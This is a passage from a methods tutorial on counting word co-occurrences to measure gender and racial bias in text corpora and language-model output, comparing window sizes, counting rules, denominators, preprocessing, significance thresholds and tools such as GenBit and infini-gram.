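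They scored three training corpora both ways, along with the text that language models trained on them produced. They also scored models that they had trained to be less biased, at several strengths. The table shows the average absolute score, with the fixed window before the weighted one. The last column uses whichever strength gave the lowest score with the fixed window:

| Corpus | Training text | Model's text | Model's text after bias reduction |
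|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.83 / 3.81 | 0.74 / 2.23 | 0.63 / 2.56 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.80 / 3.70 | 0.70 / 3.48 | 0.61 / 1.88 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.72 / 0.77 | 0.51 / 0.43 | 0.34 / 0.79 |

With the fixed window, the three training corpora look similar, and the Penn Treebank is 15% more biased than the CNN and Daily Mail articles. With the weighted window, it is five times as biased as those articles. A claim such as "news articles are slightly less gendered than Wikipedia" would be a serious understatement with the weighted window, although it would be true with the fixed one.

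The choice of window also affects whether bias reduction appears to work. It does on all three corpora with the fixed window, but only on WikiText-2 with the weighted window. For the Penn Treebank and the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the weighted score rose at every strength of bias reduction that Bordia and Bowman tried, and for the news articles it nearly doubled at the strength shown. They write that the two windows show the same pattern, but their figures support this for only one corpus.

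Some results hold under both rules. Every model's text scores as less biased than its training text, and the slope that links words' scores in the model's text to their training scores is below 1. The slopes are 0.40 and 0.38 for the Penn Treebank, 0.29 and 0.15 for WikiText-2, and 0.22 and 0.29 for the news articles.

The weighted scores are puzzlingly large, because more distant words should add background and pull scores towards neutral. An average absolute score of 3.81 means that a typical word is about 45 times as likely near one gender's words as near the other's. The constant shift in Bordia and Bowman's formula cannot be the cause, because adding a constant does not change the standard deviation, which also rises, from 1.00 to 4.65 for the Penn Treebank.

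Bordia and Bowman recommend exponential weighting because it makes the measure more stable, but on two of their three corpora it made the scores far more spread out. Very small weights may explain this. Suppose a word occurs once, with a male term five words away and the nearest female term 80 words away. The fixed window contains no female term, so the word has no ratio unless the analyst smooths the counts. Exponential weighting counts the female term, but its weight is smaller than the male term's by a factor of 0.95 to the power of 75, or about 1 to 47. The word therefore gets a score of about −3.85 before any correction for group size. A corpus with many rare words and long stretches about men would have many such scores. The CNN and Daily Mail sample may be the exception because Bordia and Bowman kept only about one sentence in a hundred, which may have left both genders close to most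 words. They do not discuss the difference, so this remains a guess.

### How many sentences match a reader's judgement

Bommasani and Liang approached the choice from the other side, by asking which unit best reproduces what people conclude from the text. They expected readers to draw on the wider context and a word count to be more brittle, so they varied the context from one sentence to five. They then compared the automatic scores of eight occupations in Wikipedia with scores from human annotators:

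| Sentences per context | Rank correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The rank correlation measures whether the two methods put the occupations in the same order, and R² measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. Bommasani and Liang chose three sentences as their default because both figures peak there. This fits the way English uses pronouns, since a "she" that refers to a nurse may come a sentence or two after the word "nurse".

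However, eight occupations are too few to settle which context length is best. Swapping two neighbours in the automatic ranking changes the correlation by about 0.1 if the annotators ranked them four places apart. Two such swaps would be enough to produce the entire rise from 0.73 to 0.90. R² varies by only 0.05 across the table, and it is high partly because of "businesswoman" and "businessman", which any sensible unit will separate. The test also covers only one corpus and one counting rule. Bommasani and Liang discard contexts that mention both genders, which longer contexts do more often, so a different rule could favour a different length.

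Three sentences of Wikipedia are perhaps 60 words, which is much wider than Bordia and Bowman's 20-word window but narrower than most windows in the disease studies. An analyst of tweets or legal contracts has little reason to use the same window.

### Why an unchanged ranking proves little

Researchers who vary the context unit usually report that it made no difference. Hansen and colleagues counted race and gender terms near diseases in windows of 20, 100, 200 and 500 words in total, and in whole documents. They report consistent results across the windows, with some variation for whole documents, and used the 100-word window for their main analysis. They show the comparison in a line chart for each disease, without a table of the numbers. Wambsganss and colleagues tried windows of 10 to 60 words in total and an unlimited weighted window, and found no significant difference between the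 fixed and unlimited versions.

The German study was unlikely to find an effect of window size because its reviews showed almost no bias. The average score of each group of reviews was between −0.10 and 0.12. The students all reviewed business plans, and in the online part of the study they all reviewed the same one, on a neutral topic connected with ski lessons. The study's result does not contradict Bordia and Bowman's fivefold gap, which appeared in large corpora with many strongly gendered words.

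Chen and colleagues assumed that a disease and the group it affects would appear within a sentence or a short paragraph of each other, and that longer distances would mostly add false hits, so they compared windows of 50, 100 and 250 tokens. The top rank was the same at all three sizes, and they then used 250 throughout.

This is a weak test for race because white people rank first for 87 of the 89 diseases. Suppose that for one disease a narrow window gives 70% white hits, 20% Black and 10% for everyone else, while a wide one gives 45%, 40% and 15%. White people rank first in both, but the number of Black hits per white hit triples. A study of racial bias would report very different findings from the two windows, yet the test would show no change. The test is stricter for gender, where men rank first for 59 diseases and women for the rest, because more of those counts should be close. Even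 there, a disease could go from 90% male to 55% male without changing which gender ranks first.

Rank order among frequent words and groups tends to be stable because it takes a lot of background co-occurrence to reverse a large difference. The size of an association is much less stable, and so is any comparison that depends on size, such as which of two corpora is more biased or whether a treatment worked. Words close to the neutral point can also change direction, especially when the analyst uses group shares.

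Small groups are affected differently, because narrowing the window removes data as well as background. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* reports that a set of 363 short texts yielded about eighty million word pairs with whole documents as the context, but only a few million with a window of five. The embeddings built directly from the counts were noisier with the smaller window.

In Hansen and colleagues' study, about a million disease mentions had a race term in the 100-word window, and 0.86% of the race terms referred to Pacific Islanders. That is roughly 8,800 co-occurrences, or fewer than 500 for an average disease. A 20-word window covers a fifth as much text, so if race terms were evenly spread, it would leave about 100 per disease, and far fewer for the rarer ones. A few articles could then determine which disease appears most closely linked to Pacific Islanders, while the ranking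 of white and Black people would barely change.

A better check would report each group's share and number of hits at every window size. Chen and colleagues have published their raw counts for all three windows and every disease, so anyone can calculate how much the shares changed while the top rank stayed the same.

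## What counts as one co-occurrence

After choosing the word lists and the context unit, an analyst still needs a rule for what counts as one co-occurrence. In the sample text, each sentence added at most one co-occurrence for each pairing of occupation and group, and "She met the doctor and his nurse" counted for both women and men. Other rules are equally defensible, and some reverse the result.

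### Once per context or once per pair of words

The main alternative is to count every pair of words. A passage with two mentions of "nurse" and three female terms then adds six female hits instead of one. This makes no difference to the sample text when the context unit is the sentence, because no sentence has two terms for the same group. With whole documents it does:

| Counting rule, by document | "Doctor", female to male | "Nurse", female to male |
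|---|---|---|
| Once per document | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 |
| Once per pair of words | 5 to 4 | 4 to 5 |

When the program counts pairs, "doctor" leans female and "nurse" leans male, the opposite of what a reader would conclude. Four of the five female hits for "doctor" come from the second document, which mentions the doctor twice and contains both "she" and "her".

quanteda, a text-analysis package for the programming language R, offers both rules, and its documentation has a compact example with letters instead of words. The three texts are "a a a b b c", "a a c e" and "a c e f g". If the program counts pairs, "a" co-occurs six times with "b" and six times with "c". But all six pairs with "b" are in the first text, while "a" and "c" appear together in all three. Counting once per text gives one for "b" and three for "c".

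Counting pairs also gives long documents disproportionate weight. A document twice as long as another, and otherwise similar, has about twice as many mentions of the occupation and twice as many gendered words, so about four times as many pairs. One long biography of a male nurse could outweigh many short news items about female nurses.

Closely related measures can count co-occurrences differently. Bommasani and Liang give each context a score of 0 or 1 for each group, while HELM counts each gendered word. In HELM's example about the mathematician, counting once per output would change the split from 3:1 to 2:1.

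### Overlapping windows

With windows, one gendered word can fall near two mentions of the same occupation. The second sample document contains "She met the doctor and his nurse. The doctor smiled." The word "his" comes two words after the first "doctor" and three words before the second. With a window of three words on each side, "his" adds two male hits, and the total for "doctor" is two female and three male. If each gendered word counts only once, the total is two female and two male.

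The count also depends on which list the windows are centred on. A script on GitHub compares quanteda's pair count with a rule that counts each window at most once. In one of its texts, "b a b c", both windows around a "b" contain an "a", but only one window around an "a" contains a "b". Across the script's three short texts, the once-per-window count is three in one direction and two in the other. Likewise, if "she" appears on both sides of "nurse", windows around the pronouns give two hits and a window around "nurse" gives one. An analyst who wants to know what proportion of nurse mentions are female should centre the windows on "nurse" and count each window once per group.

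### Contexts that name both groups

Only one sentence in the sample text, "She met the doctor and his nurse", has both female and male terms. An analyst can count it for both groups, give each group half a hit, or apply the exclusive rule and drop it:

| Rule for a mixed sentence | "Doctor", female to male | "Nurse", female to male |
|---|---|---|
| Count it for both groups | 1 to 2 | 2 to 2 |
| Give each group half a hit | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 1.5 |
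| Count it for neither (exclusive rule) | 0 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Bommasani and Liang use the exclusive rule because a context that names only one group is less ambiguous. Their evidence is a footnote, without figures, about pilot experiments on English Wikipedia. The rule raised precision (the proportion of counted contexts that really link the occupation to the group) "with fairly marginal cost in recall" (the proportion of real links that the count finds).

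The sample text shows the same trade-off, though it is far too small to estimate the loss in recall reliably. Counting mixed sentences for both groups gives seven hits, three of them correct (the female nurse in the first sentence and the two male hits for "doctor"). The exclusive rule leaves three hits, two of them correct, so precision rises from 43% to 67% and recall falls from 100% to 67%.

The exclusive rule also makes imbalances look larger. Suppose 50 contexts that mention "engineer" have a male term and 20 have a female term, with 10 contexts included in both figures. If mixed contexts count for both groups, the female share is 20 out of 70, or 29%. If they count for neither, it is 10 out of 50, or 20%. The rule subtracts the same number from both counts, which always reduces the smaller group's share.

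The gap grows with the length of the context. If longer contexts raise the figures to 90 with a male term, 60 with a female term and 54 with both, the female share is 40% when mixed contexts count for both groups and 14% under the exclusive rule. At both context lengths, the overlap is exactly what chance would produce, so the difference comes from the rule alone. With Bommasani and Liang's default of three sentences, the exclusive rule would discard the entire sample text, because each document has three sentences and mentions both women and men.

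The rule discards most passages in which men and women deal with each other, such as accounts of marriages or of male doctors and their female patients, so the discarded contexts are not a random sample. Which passages it discards also depends on the word lists. If the analyst adds "wife" to the female list, the rule drops "The doctor called his wife", and "doctor" loses the male hit it got from "his".

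With more than two groups, the rule discards any context that compares them, which would include many medical studies that report patients' ethnicity. But it keeps contexts that mention one listed group alongside an unlisted one. Bommasani and Liang have no list for Black people, so a passage about white and Black patients would count as an unambiguous mention of white people.

The rule also keeps contexts in which the only gendered word refers to someone else, such as "He thanked the nurse". Bommasani and Liang's automatic score for "nurse" in Wikipedia implies that 60% of the counted contexts are female, while the score based on human judgements implies 87%.

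### The denominator

To turn hits into a percentage, the analyst has to divide by something. The sample text allows three denominators, here with mixed sentences counting for both groups:

| Male hits as a percentage of | "Doctor" | "Nurse" |
|---|---|---|
| all sentences that mention the occupation | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| sentences that mention the occupation and any gendered term | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
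| all hits for the occupation | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

"Doctor" and "nurse" have the same male percentage in the first row but not in the others. In the first two rows, the female and male percentages for one occupation can add up to more than 100%, because a mixed sentence counts toward both.

Hansen and colleagues calculate a "representation percentage" by dividing the number of windows around a disease that contain a group's terms by the number of all windows around that disease. Only 8% of disease mentions had a race term within 50 words, against 43% for gender terms, so this denominator makes the racial figures small. Black people's share of the race terms was eight percentage points higher than white people's. As percentages of all disease mentions, the figures are roughly 3.8% for Black people and 3.1% for white people, so the gap is less than one point, although the ratio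 between the groups is the same.

Dividing by all mentions makes it harder to compare different kinds of text. Gender terms appeared near 64% of disease mentions in books but only 4.5% in arXiv, a collection of scientific papers. If half of those terms were female in both sources, women's representation percentage would be 32% in books and about 2% in the papers. The gap would reflect how rarely scientific papers mention individual people, not how they treat women. Also reporting each group's share of the hits avoids this confusion.

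The figures published by Hansen and colleagues imply two different totals for disease mentions. They report 8,630,598 mentions with a gender term, or 43.27%, which implies about 19.9 million mentions overall. They report 1,023,803 with a race term, or 8.23%, which implies about 12.4 million. The totals should match, because both percentages describe the same diseases and the same window. The percentages may be averages over the sources, which the paper uses when it compares window sizes. Alternatively, one count may add up keywords while the other adds up windows.

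### Preparing the text

Before counting, most programs clean the text, and each step can change the result without leaving any trace in the final table.

Unless the text is converted to lower case, a program with a lower-case list misses every pronoun at the start of a sentence. In the sample text, it would miss "He", "She" and "Her", and the sentence counts would change to 0 to 2 for "doctor" and 1 to 1 for "nurse". But lower-casing also merges different words, so the name "Chip" becomes "chip", and the disease "AIDS" becomes the same word as the "aids" in "hearing aids".

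Punctuation causes similar problems. Valentini and colleagues remove all symbols other than letters and digits. Deleting the apostrophe in "she's" produces "shes", which is on no list, but replacing it with a space leaves "she", which is counted.

Valentini and colleagues also split Wikipedia into sentences and treated each one as a separate document. Their corpus has about 1.7 billion words in 78.1 million sentences, or about 22 words per sentence. Their window covers ten words on each side but stops at sentence boundaries, so for a word in the middle of an average sentence, it gives about the same count as using the whole sentence.

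Many analysts also remove common words, which does more harm than the widening of windows described earlier. English stop-word lists usually include "he", "she", "his" and "her", so this step can delete the group terms themselves, and it would leave no hits in the sample text. The quanteda tutorial *Construct a FCM* removes stop words, punctuation and all terms with fewer than 100 occurrences before it builds the table of co-occurrences. That is reasonable for studying the topics of news articles, but it would ruin a count based on pronouns.

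Removing rare words before pairing widens context windows, and widens them more in some passages than in others. Valentini and colleagues dropped every word with fewer than 100 occurrences before they formed the word pairs. In "The surgeon Oyelaran Kowalczyk thanked her team", "her" is four words from "surgeon". If both names are too rare to keep, "her" is only two words away, and a two-word window includes it. Windows therefore reach furthest in passages with many unusual names and technical terms, which may well be the passages about particular professions.

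Duplicated documents can change a result more than any of these steps. Suppose 1,000 articles mention a pilot, and the pilot is a woman in 200 of them. If one of the 200 is a press release that 299 other websites copied, the share of articles with a female pilot rises from 20% to 38% (499 of 1,299). A study of what writers think of pilots should count the press release once, but a study of what a language model learned should count every copy in its training data. Chen and colleagues used the deduplicated version of the Pile.

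Finding the copies requires another threshold, since websites often change a headline or a name. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) faced a similar problem in *Infini-gram* when they removed documents that overlapped with their test data. They discarded a document if at least 80% of its 13-token sequences also appeared in the test set. A lower threshold would treat more near-copies as duplicates.

### Filtering by post, then counting by sentence

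*Argument from Old Man's View* (Spliethöver and Wachsmuth, 2020) shows how several of these rules combine. It examines three collections of English online debates: the Internet Argument Corpus (about 16,000 debates from several websites), the Reddit forum ChangeMyView (about 65,000) and debate.org (about 78,000). Spliethöver and Wachsmuth measured bias with embeddings, then counted co-occurrences to investigate the reasons for the scores.

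First, they removed stop words, punctuation and web addresses, collected all words within ten words on either side of each group term, and inspected the 100 most common. Second, they paired every group term with every attribute term. For each pair, they kept only the posts containing both words, split those posts into sentences, and counted how often the two words shared a sentence. Because every pair has its own count, a sentence with three different male terms and two mathematical terms adds six to the total.

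Keeping only posts that contain both words does not change the number of hits, because any sentence that contains both belongs to such a post. But dividing by the number of remaining posts would distort the rates. Suppose "she" appears in 1,000 posts, 50 of which also contain a mathematical term, and "he" appears in 5,000 posts, 500 of which do. A mathematical term shares a sentence with "she" in 10 posts and with "he" in 100. That is 1% of all posts with "she" and 2% of all posts with "he", so mathematics is more strongly associated with "he". Among the filtered posts, the rate is 20% for both pronouns, so the difference disappears.

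Spliethöver and Wachsmuth avoid this problem by reporting plain counts, but these have a weakness of their own. On debate.org, "he" shared a sentence with a mathematical term 1,662 times and "she" only 178 times, which they present as support for the bias in the embeddings. Men come up far more often than women in these debates, however, and male terms also had more co-occurrences with words about the arts:

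| Corpus | Male terms with maths / arts | Female terms with maths / arts | Maths hits per arts hit, male and female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Argument Corpus | 1,108 / 732 | 244 / 156 | 1.51 and 1.56 |
| ChangeMyView | 4,586 / 3,976 | 2,006 / 1,653 | 1.15 and 1.21 |
| debate.org | 3,790 / 1,957 | 572 / 438 | 1.94 and 1.31 |

Relative to the arts, mathematics leans male only on debate.org. It leans very slightly female in ChangeMyView and the Internet Argument Corpus, even though the male counts are several times the female counts. The embedding test gave the same directions for debate.org and ChangeMyView, but a male lean for the Internet Argument Corpus.

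### Counting with a prebuilt index

Reading through a trillion-token corpus takes days. Chen and colleagues needed about 72 hours on a 64-core machine for each stage of their count. Liu and colleagues built Infini-gram, which avoids this by indexing the corpus once and then looking up each phrase in the index.

The index is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. In the sample text, ignoring capitals, the positions that begin "the doctor and his", "the doctor called his" and "the doctor smiled" are next to each other. To count "the doctor", the program finds the first and last entries in that block and calculates its length. On RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens, building the index took about two days, and counting a phrase of any length takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. Liu and colleagues indexed four corpora with five trillion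 tokens in total.

This kind of lookup finds only exact strings, so the analyst has to list every variant. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, used infini-gram to trace where chatbots' statements about their own consciousness come from. The counts are case-sensitive, so Šekrst looked up each phrase with and without an initial capital, and with straight and curly apostrophes, then added the results. The most common form of one comparison phrase, "I don't have time", accounts for 74% of its occurrences in the Pile but only 52% in Dolma. Relative to corpus size, the phrase is 14% more frequent in Dolma if only that form is counted, and 62% more frequent if all four forms are. A comparison of gendered words in two corpora could go wrong in the same way, for example if one corpus has more text in capitals.

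Co-occurrences are harder to look up than phrases. Infini-gram can search for "nurse" combined with "she" or "her", but according to the paper this search returns whole documents, the context unit where the least bias shows up. To count within a window or a sentence, the analyst can use the index to find each "nurse", fetch the surrounding text and apply the counting rules to it. Chen and colleagues used infini-gram for a second set of counts, which they published alongside their own.

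An index also doesn't distinguish between the meanings of a word. Chen and colleagues gave up on tagging the racial uses of "white" because tagging the entire Pile would have taken too much computing time. But a count needs tags only for the passages that contain a match. The million or so windows with a race term in Hansen and colleagues' study contain roughly 100 million words, less than a hundredth of one percent of the corpus. Finding the matches first and tagging only those passages would have taken far less computing time, although the tagger would still make some mistakes.

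### Negation, quotation and reference

None of these rules depends on what a sentence means. "She is a doctor, not a nurse" adds a female hit for both occupations. "He was wrong to say that women cannot be pilots" criticises a stereotype, but if "women" is on the list, it adds the same hits as a sentence that endorses the stereotype, or no hits under the exclusive rule.

The most common problem is probably that a word near a group term doesn't describe the person the term refers to. Hansen and colleagues give the example "He discovered ovarian cancer", in which a male pronoun appears near a disease that the man does not have. Names can also mislead. In the debate.org corpus, Spliethöver and Wachsmuth found that "Sarah", one of the female names on their list, often appeared with "Palin", the American politician. As a result, "president" and "conservative" were among the words that co-occurred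 most often with the female names, although the count mostly measured what people on the site wrote about one woman.

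## Cut-offs, rare words and statistical significance

A program can score every word that appears near a group term, but many of those scores mean little, either because they rest on two or three co-occurrences or because they differ from neutral by only a few per cent, even with thousands of co-occurrences. Analysts use thresholds to decide which scores to report. A minimum count drops words with too little data, a minimum score drops words that lean too weakly to be called biased, and a significance level drops words whose lean could easily be due to chance.

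The table applies a minimum of 10 hits, a minimum log conditional ratio of 0.65 in either direction and a significance level of 5% to four invented words. Both groups have the same number of context words.

| Female and male hits | Score | Minimum count | Minimum score | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 1.39 | fails | passes | fails |
| 20 and 10 | 0.69 | passes | passes | fails |
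| 10,500 and 10,000 | 0.05 | passes | fails | passes |
| 20,000 and 10,000 | 0.69 | passes | passes | passes |

The word in the first row has the highest score but the weakest evidence. The word in the third row almost certainly leans female, but only by 5%, which few people would call a stereotype. Each of these thresholds, used alone, would let through at least one of the first three words.

### Minimum counts and small groups

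Valentini and colleagues score only words that occur at least 100 times, which leaves 222,144 words in the 2021 English Wikipedia. Just over half of these occur no more than 316 times. Female terms make up about 0.5% of that corpus and male terms about 1.5%, so a neutral word that occurs 100 times, with 20 context words around each occurrence, would have roughly 10 female hits and 29 male ones. With so few hits, the word's score is very uncertain, and its conditional ratio has to reach about 2 to 1 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

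Other studies use different minimum counts. Gadhia and colleagues started from 284 occupation titles, removed entries such as "retiree" and "assassin", and kept only titles that occur at least 500 times in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, which left 84. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which examines German text written by models, scores any word that occurs at least twice and examines the words with the largest scores. If the outputs for each gender are equally long, a neutral word that occurs twice has a 50% chance of appearing both times in the same gender's outputs. A ranking with such a low minimum will therefore include many words by chance.

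Minimum counts affect small groups most. Suppose an analyst requires 20 hits with each group before scoring a disease. If two groups are mentioned equally often, a neutral disease needs about 40 hits in total. But Pacific Islanders accounted for only 0.86% of the race terms near diseases in the study by Hansen and colleagues, so a neutral disease would need about 2,300 hits before 20 of them were likely to concern Pacific Islanders. Rare diseases would be excluded for this group but not for the others. Words typical of a small group, such as the name of a job or ceremony that few outsiders mention, also tend to be rare, so a minimum count removes some of the words that would reveal most about how a text describes that group.

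Requiring even one hit per group can exclude far more words found near one group's terms than near the other's. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (Belem, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) scores words by how much more strongly they are associated with "she" than with "he" in the Pile, which requires at least one hit with each pronoun. About 66% of the words in the Pile occur near "he" at least once, 44% occur near "she", and 42% occur near both. The rule drops 24% of the words because they appear only near "he", and fewer than 2% because they appear only near "she". Many of the dropped words are rare, and some are Spanish, in which "he" is a verb form, but the 24% also includes any words used only about men.

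The rarer the group terms, the fewer words can get a score:

| Pair of group terms | Words with a score |
|---|---|
| she, he | 55,476 |
| woman, man | 30,039 |
| daughter, son | 17,407 |
| stepmother, stepfather | 1,002 |
| herself, himself | 0 |

The last row is very unlikely to be right for a corpus as large as the Pile. The program probably deleted both words during cleaning, so a zero in such a table can also indicate a processing error.

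### Minimum scores: the case of UnStereoEval

Belem and colleagues built UnStereoEval, a set of sentences without gendered associations, to test whether language models still prefer one pronoun in sentences such as "We appreciate that she's here". To score words, they removed stop words, counted co-occurrences in ten-word windows, and subtracted each word's PMI with "he" from its PMI with "she". Each sentence takes the score of its word furthest from zero, and stays in the test only if the absolute value of that score is no higher than a cut-off.

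They applied cut-offs of 0.8, 0.65 and 0.5 to three sets of sentences that they had generated with ChatGPT, using up to 5, 10 or 20 words per sentence. They also applied them to WinoBias and to Winogender, a similar test:

| Sentences | No cut-off | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 words | 4,404 | 3,978 | 3,698 | 3,069 |
| Up to 10 words | 4,740 | 3,916 | 3,401 | 2,397 |
| Up to 20 words | 4,839 | 3,561 | 2,828 | 1,456 |
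| WinoBias | 1,586 | 675 | 409 | 186 |
| Winogender | 240 | 150 | 107 | 69 |

Longer sentences fail more often because each extra word is another chance to exceed the cut-off. Only 12% of WinoBias sentences remain at the strictest setting, as expected for a test designed to contain stereotypes.

The main conclusion hardly depends on the cut-off. Belem and colleagues call a model fair on a pair of sentences if it gives neither sentence more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. The 28 models were fair on only 9% to 41% of the short generated sentences. Tightening the cut-off to 0.65 changed each model's figure by at most 1.3 percentage points on those sentences, 6.2 on WinoBias and 11.8 on Winogender.

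The larger changes are also less certain than the published margins of error suggest. Those margins match a sample of about 4,400 sentences for every set, even Winogender, which has only 107 left at a cut-off of 0.65. For a model that is fair on 44% of those 107 sentences, the published standard deviation is 0.75 points, but the same formula with the correct sample size gives 4.8. The change of 11.8 points may therefore be largely noise.

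The meaning of the cut-off is also uncertain, because Belem and colleagues do not state the base of the logarithm in their PMI. With natural logarithms, a cut-off of 0.65 allows a word to be up to 1.9 times as strongly associated with one pronoun as with the other. With base ten, which they use when comparing sentence probabilities, the limit is 4.5 times. Some plainly gendered sentences, including ones that began with "Brad" and "John", passed even the strictest cut-off, and a separate check by ChatGPT had to remove them.

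A minimum score works better for building a test like UnStereoEval than for discovering biased words. If a neutral word has about 10 hits with each group, chance will push its score beyond 0.65 about one time in seven. In UnStereoEval, this error removes one harmless sentence. A search of a whole vocabulary would instead report the word as biased, and it could repeat the error across many thousands of rare words.

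### How GenBit turns a score into a verdict

GenBit, a Microsoft library that measures gender bias in datasets, counts the words near its lists of gendered terms, by default within five words, and gives more distant words slightly less weight. It applies its frequency cut-off to the whole corpus, leaving out words below a set percentile (80 in the documentation's example), so the minimum count rises with the size of the corpus. The main result, `genbit_score`, is the average absolute log conditional ratio of the remaining words.

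According to the *Responsible-AI-Toolbox-GenBit* documentation, a score above 0.30 for English text indicates "moderate" gender bias that may harm a model trained on the data. The threshold is 0.60 for French, German and Spanish, 1.00 for Italian and 1.10 for Russian. The documentation recommends using at least 400 documents and 600 different words, and reading the score together with the percentages of male and female terms.

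*GenBiT*, the paper by Sengupta, Maher and colleagues that introduced the tool, gives Bordia and Bowman's formula, which corrects twice for the size of each group. The tool's documentation gives the ordinary conditional ratio, and the published results fit the documentation. On one test set with 2.3 times as many male as female terms, the average score was 0.22, whereas the second correction would have shifted every word's score by 0.82.

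Sengupta and colleagues tested the score on sets of 300 to 750 sentences that they had balanced by hand to contain almost equal numbers of male and female terms. These sets scored between 0.16 and 0.19. Adding 100 sentences with female terms to the largest set raised its score to 0.31, and adding another 100 raised it to 0.44.

An average of absolute values is zero only if every word is perfectly balanced, so chance alone produces a positive score. If every word in a corpus were neutral and had about 10 hits with each gender, the average would be about 0.36, and the corpus would count as moderately biased under the English threshold. A percentile cut-off does not prevent this, because in a small corpus even the most frequent fifth of words may have few hits.

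Samples of English news commentary scored 1.27 to 1.58, far above the threshold. Sengupta and colleagues then added generated sentences about women, which lowered the male share of gendered terms from about 80% to below 60%, but the scores only fell to between 1.26 and 1.52. The threshold cannot help anyone choose between news datasets, because all ordinary news text exceeds it by a factor of four.

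Sengupta and colleagues also argue that a change of 0.1 is meaningful, because the French and Italian scores rose by that much when they doubled the sample. But a larger sample from the same source should be no more biased, so the rise is better evidence that the score depends on sample size. The sample labels are also unreliable, since the sentence counts in the rows labelled 24,000 add up to about 6,000. If the counts are right, the smallest samples have the highest scores in all three languages, which is what chance would produce.

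GenBit's score for non-binary people mainly measures how a text uses general family words. The tool combines explicitly non-binary terms with words such as "sibling" and "parent" in one list, although, according to its documentation, the family words are much more frequent and mostly refer to men and women. The documentation also explains that explicitly non-binary terms miss many references to non-binary people.

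### A confidence interval for one word

Unlike a fixed minimum count, a confidence interval shows how much a score could vary by chance. Valentini and colleagues derive one by treating the conditional ratio as an odds ratio. The two are nearly equal for "lawyer" in the earlier example, where the conditional ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.0002.

The logarithm of an odds ratio has a well-known standard error, which measures its typical random variation. With f(A, w) and f(B, w) as the word's hits with the two groups, and n(A) and n(B) as the hits for all other words, it is

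> SE = √( 1/f(A, w) + 1/f(B, w) + 1/n(A) + 1/n(B) ) ≈ √( 1/f(A, w) + 1/f(B, w) )

The last two terms are negligible because n(A) and n(B) are large. The 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the interval contains zero, the word's lean is not significant at the 5% level.

Two words with the same two-to-one ratio can have very different intervals. Both groups again have the same number of context words:

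| | 20 and 10 hits | 20,000 and 10,000 hits |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Standard error | √(1/20 + 1/10) = 0.387 | √(1/20,000 + 1/10,000) = 0.012 |
| 95% interval for the score | −0.07 to 1.45 | 0.67 to 0.72 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.94 to 4.27 | 1.95 to 2.05 |

The first word could be slightly more common near male terms or more than four times as common near female terms. The smaller count contributes most of the uncertainty, so adding hits for the larger group reduces it little. If the first word had 20,000 female hits and still only 10 male ones, its standard error would be 0.32, only slightly lower than before. This is another reason why scores for small groups remain uncertain even in very large corpora.

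### Resampling the word lists

Studies that use embeddings usually estimate uncertainty differently, with a permutation test or a bootstrap. A permutation test pools all the group terms, splits them at random into two new lists, and recalculates the bias. The p-value is the share of splits that give a bias at least as large as the real one in either direction. With eight female and eight male terms, there are 12,870 possible splits. With three of each there are only 20, so the p-value can never fall below 0.10, and with one of each the test can't be used. A bootstrap draws words from each list at random, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the score varies between draws.

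*On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* compares a permutation test on embedding scores with an odds-ratio test on co-occurrence counts, using Wikipedia and 50 names that both women and men have. Only one name was significant at the 10% level in the permutation test. Most were significant in the odds-ratio test, apart from some with scores close to zero. An earlier version of the paper has a similar comparison for occupations, and only two of them were significant in the permutation test.

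The earlier version attributes the gap to short word lists, which give a permutation test little power to detect a real bias. The revised version gives a better explanation: the tests measure different kinds of uncertainty. The odds ratio estimates how much the counts could have varied by chance with the word lists fixed, while the permutation test estimates how much the result depends on which words represent each group with the text fixed.

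A name could therefore appear 5,000 times near "she" and hardly ever near "sister" or "daughter". Its count would be very precise, but its association with women in general would still be uncertain. The comparison also changes both the measure and the test, so part of the gap may come from the difference between embeddings and counts.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared PMI in training data with models' preferences for stereotyped sentences, and calculated intervals by resampling the test sentences 1,000 times. Those intervals account for the choice of sentences but not for error in the PMI values, which came from a sample of the training data. The paper also shows results for types of bias with fewer than 100 sentences in a lighter colour instead of leaving them out, which is a good alternative to a minimum count.

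### Hits that come in clumps

The odds-ratio interval assumes that hits are independent, but a document that mentions a female surgeon once will probably mention her again.

Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016) give an example from British fiction in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*. Male authors used the name "Matilda" 408 times, or 56.7 times per million words, and female authors 169 times, or 20.2 times per million. A chi-squared test, which also treats words as independent, gave a p-value below 0.0001. But only 5 of the 409 texts contain the name, and all 408 uses by male authors are in one text. A bootstrap that resamples whole texts gave a p-value of 0.78.

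The odds-ratio formula would do no better than the chi-squared test here. It would give a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 3.4 for the ratio between male and female authors, although the evidence for male authors amounts to one book.

Clumping widens the true interval, and larger clumps widen it more. If hits always came in identical groups of 25, a count of 20,000 would carry only as much information as 800 independent hits, and the standard error would be five times as large as for 20,000 independent hits. A stricter significance level cannot correct for this, because some words are much more clumped than others. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, makes this point about comparing word frequencies between two corpora, and proposes shuffling whole documents between the corpora instead of single words.

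A gender count usually takes its male and female hits from the same documents, so there are no two corpora to shuffle between. The document bootstrap suits it better:

1. Record each document's hits and context words for each group.
2. Draw as many documents as the corpus contains, at random and with repeats allowed.
3. Add up their counts and calculate the score.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a thousand times or more, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

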